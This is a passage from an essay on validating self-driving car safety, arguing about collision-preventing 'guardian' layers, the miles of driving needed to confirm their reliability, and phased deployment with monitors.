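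They also reply that no guardian can know every exception to the rules. This objection holds against a guardian that tries to enforce the whole traffic code, as the puddle and the police officer's hand signals show. It is much weaker against one that only prevents collisions, because there are few good reasons to hit something. But the narrower guardian leaves the policy to handle closed lanes, school buses and red lights. This supports GM's view that developers still have to validate the policy, even with a checking layer of the kind Waymo considers essential.

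The reply that a guardian needs validation of its own is stronger than it first appears, because validating the guardian on the road can take as many miles as testing the complete car. Suppose the policy would cause a fatal crash once per 10 million miles and the guardian prevents 99% of these crashes, leaving one per billion miles. Confirming the 99% takes about 300 such policy failures, all caught, as in the earlier calculation for joint misses. Collecting them on the road would take about 3 billion miles, the same distance needed to test the complete car directly for a rate of one fatal crash per billion miles.

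The guardian therefore saves a great deal of driving if less serious mistakes are a fair substitute for fatal ones, but none if the developer insists on waiting for fatal mistakes to happen naturally. If the policy proposes some kind of collision every 100,000 miles, collecting 300 examples takes only 30 million miles. The developer can add more examples by hiding obstacles from the policy in simulation or on a track, and can verify the guardian's arithmetic without driving at all. How well this works depends on whether the guardian catches fatal mistakes as reliably as minor ones, and the developer has to argue that it does.

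A guardian isn't strictly necessary for approval. If a driverless car without one completed several hundred million miles with an excellent record, on software that changed little, it would be unreasonable to refuse approval because of its design. But that evidence is hard to collect. In Europe, a manufacturer needs approval before its customers can drive those miles. In the US it doesn't, so other road users bear the risk while the evidence accumulates. If the car's true rate were one fatal crash per 30 million miles, a fleet would be expected to have ten fatal crashes over 300 million miles, and the first might not happen until tens of millions of miles into the test.

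A company can reduce that risk by starting with low speeds, a small area and safety drivers, and expanding only when the policy's driving record justifies it. Koopman and Wagner recommend such phased deployment alongside a monitor. Each expansion takes the policy into conditions where it has no long record, and without a monitor it also has no tested check on its decisions there.
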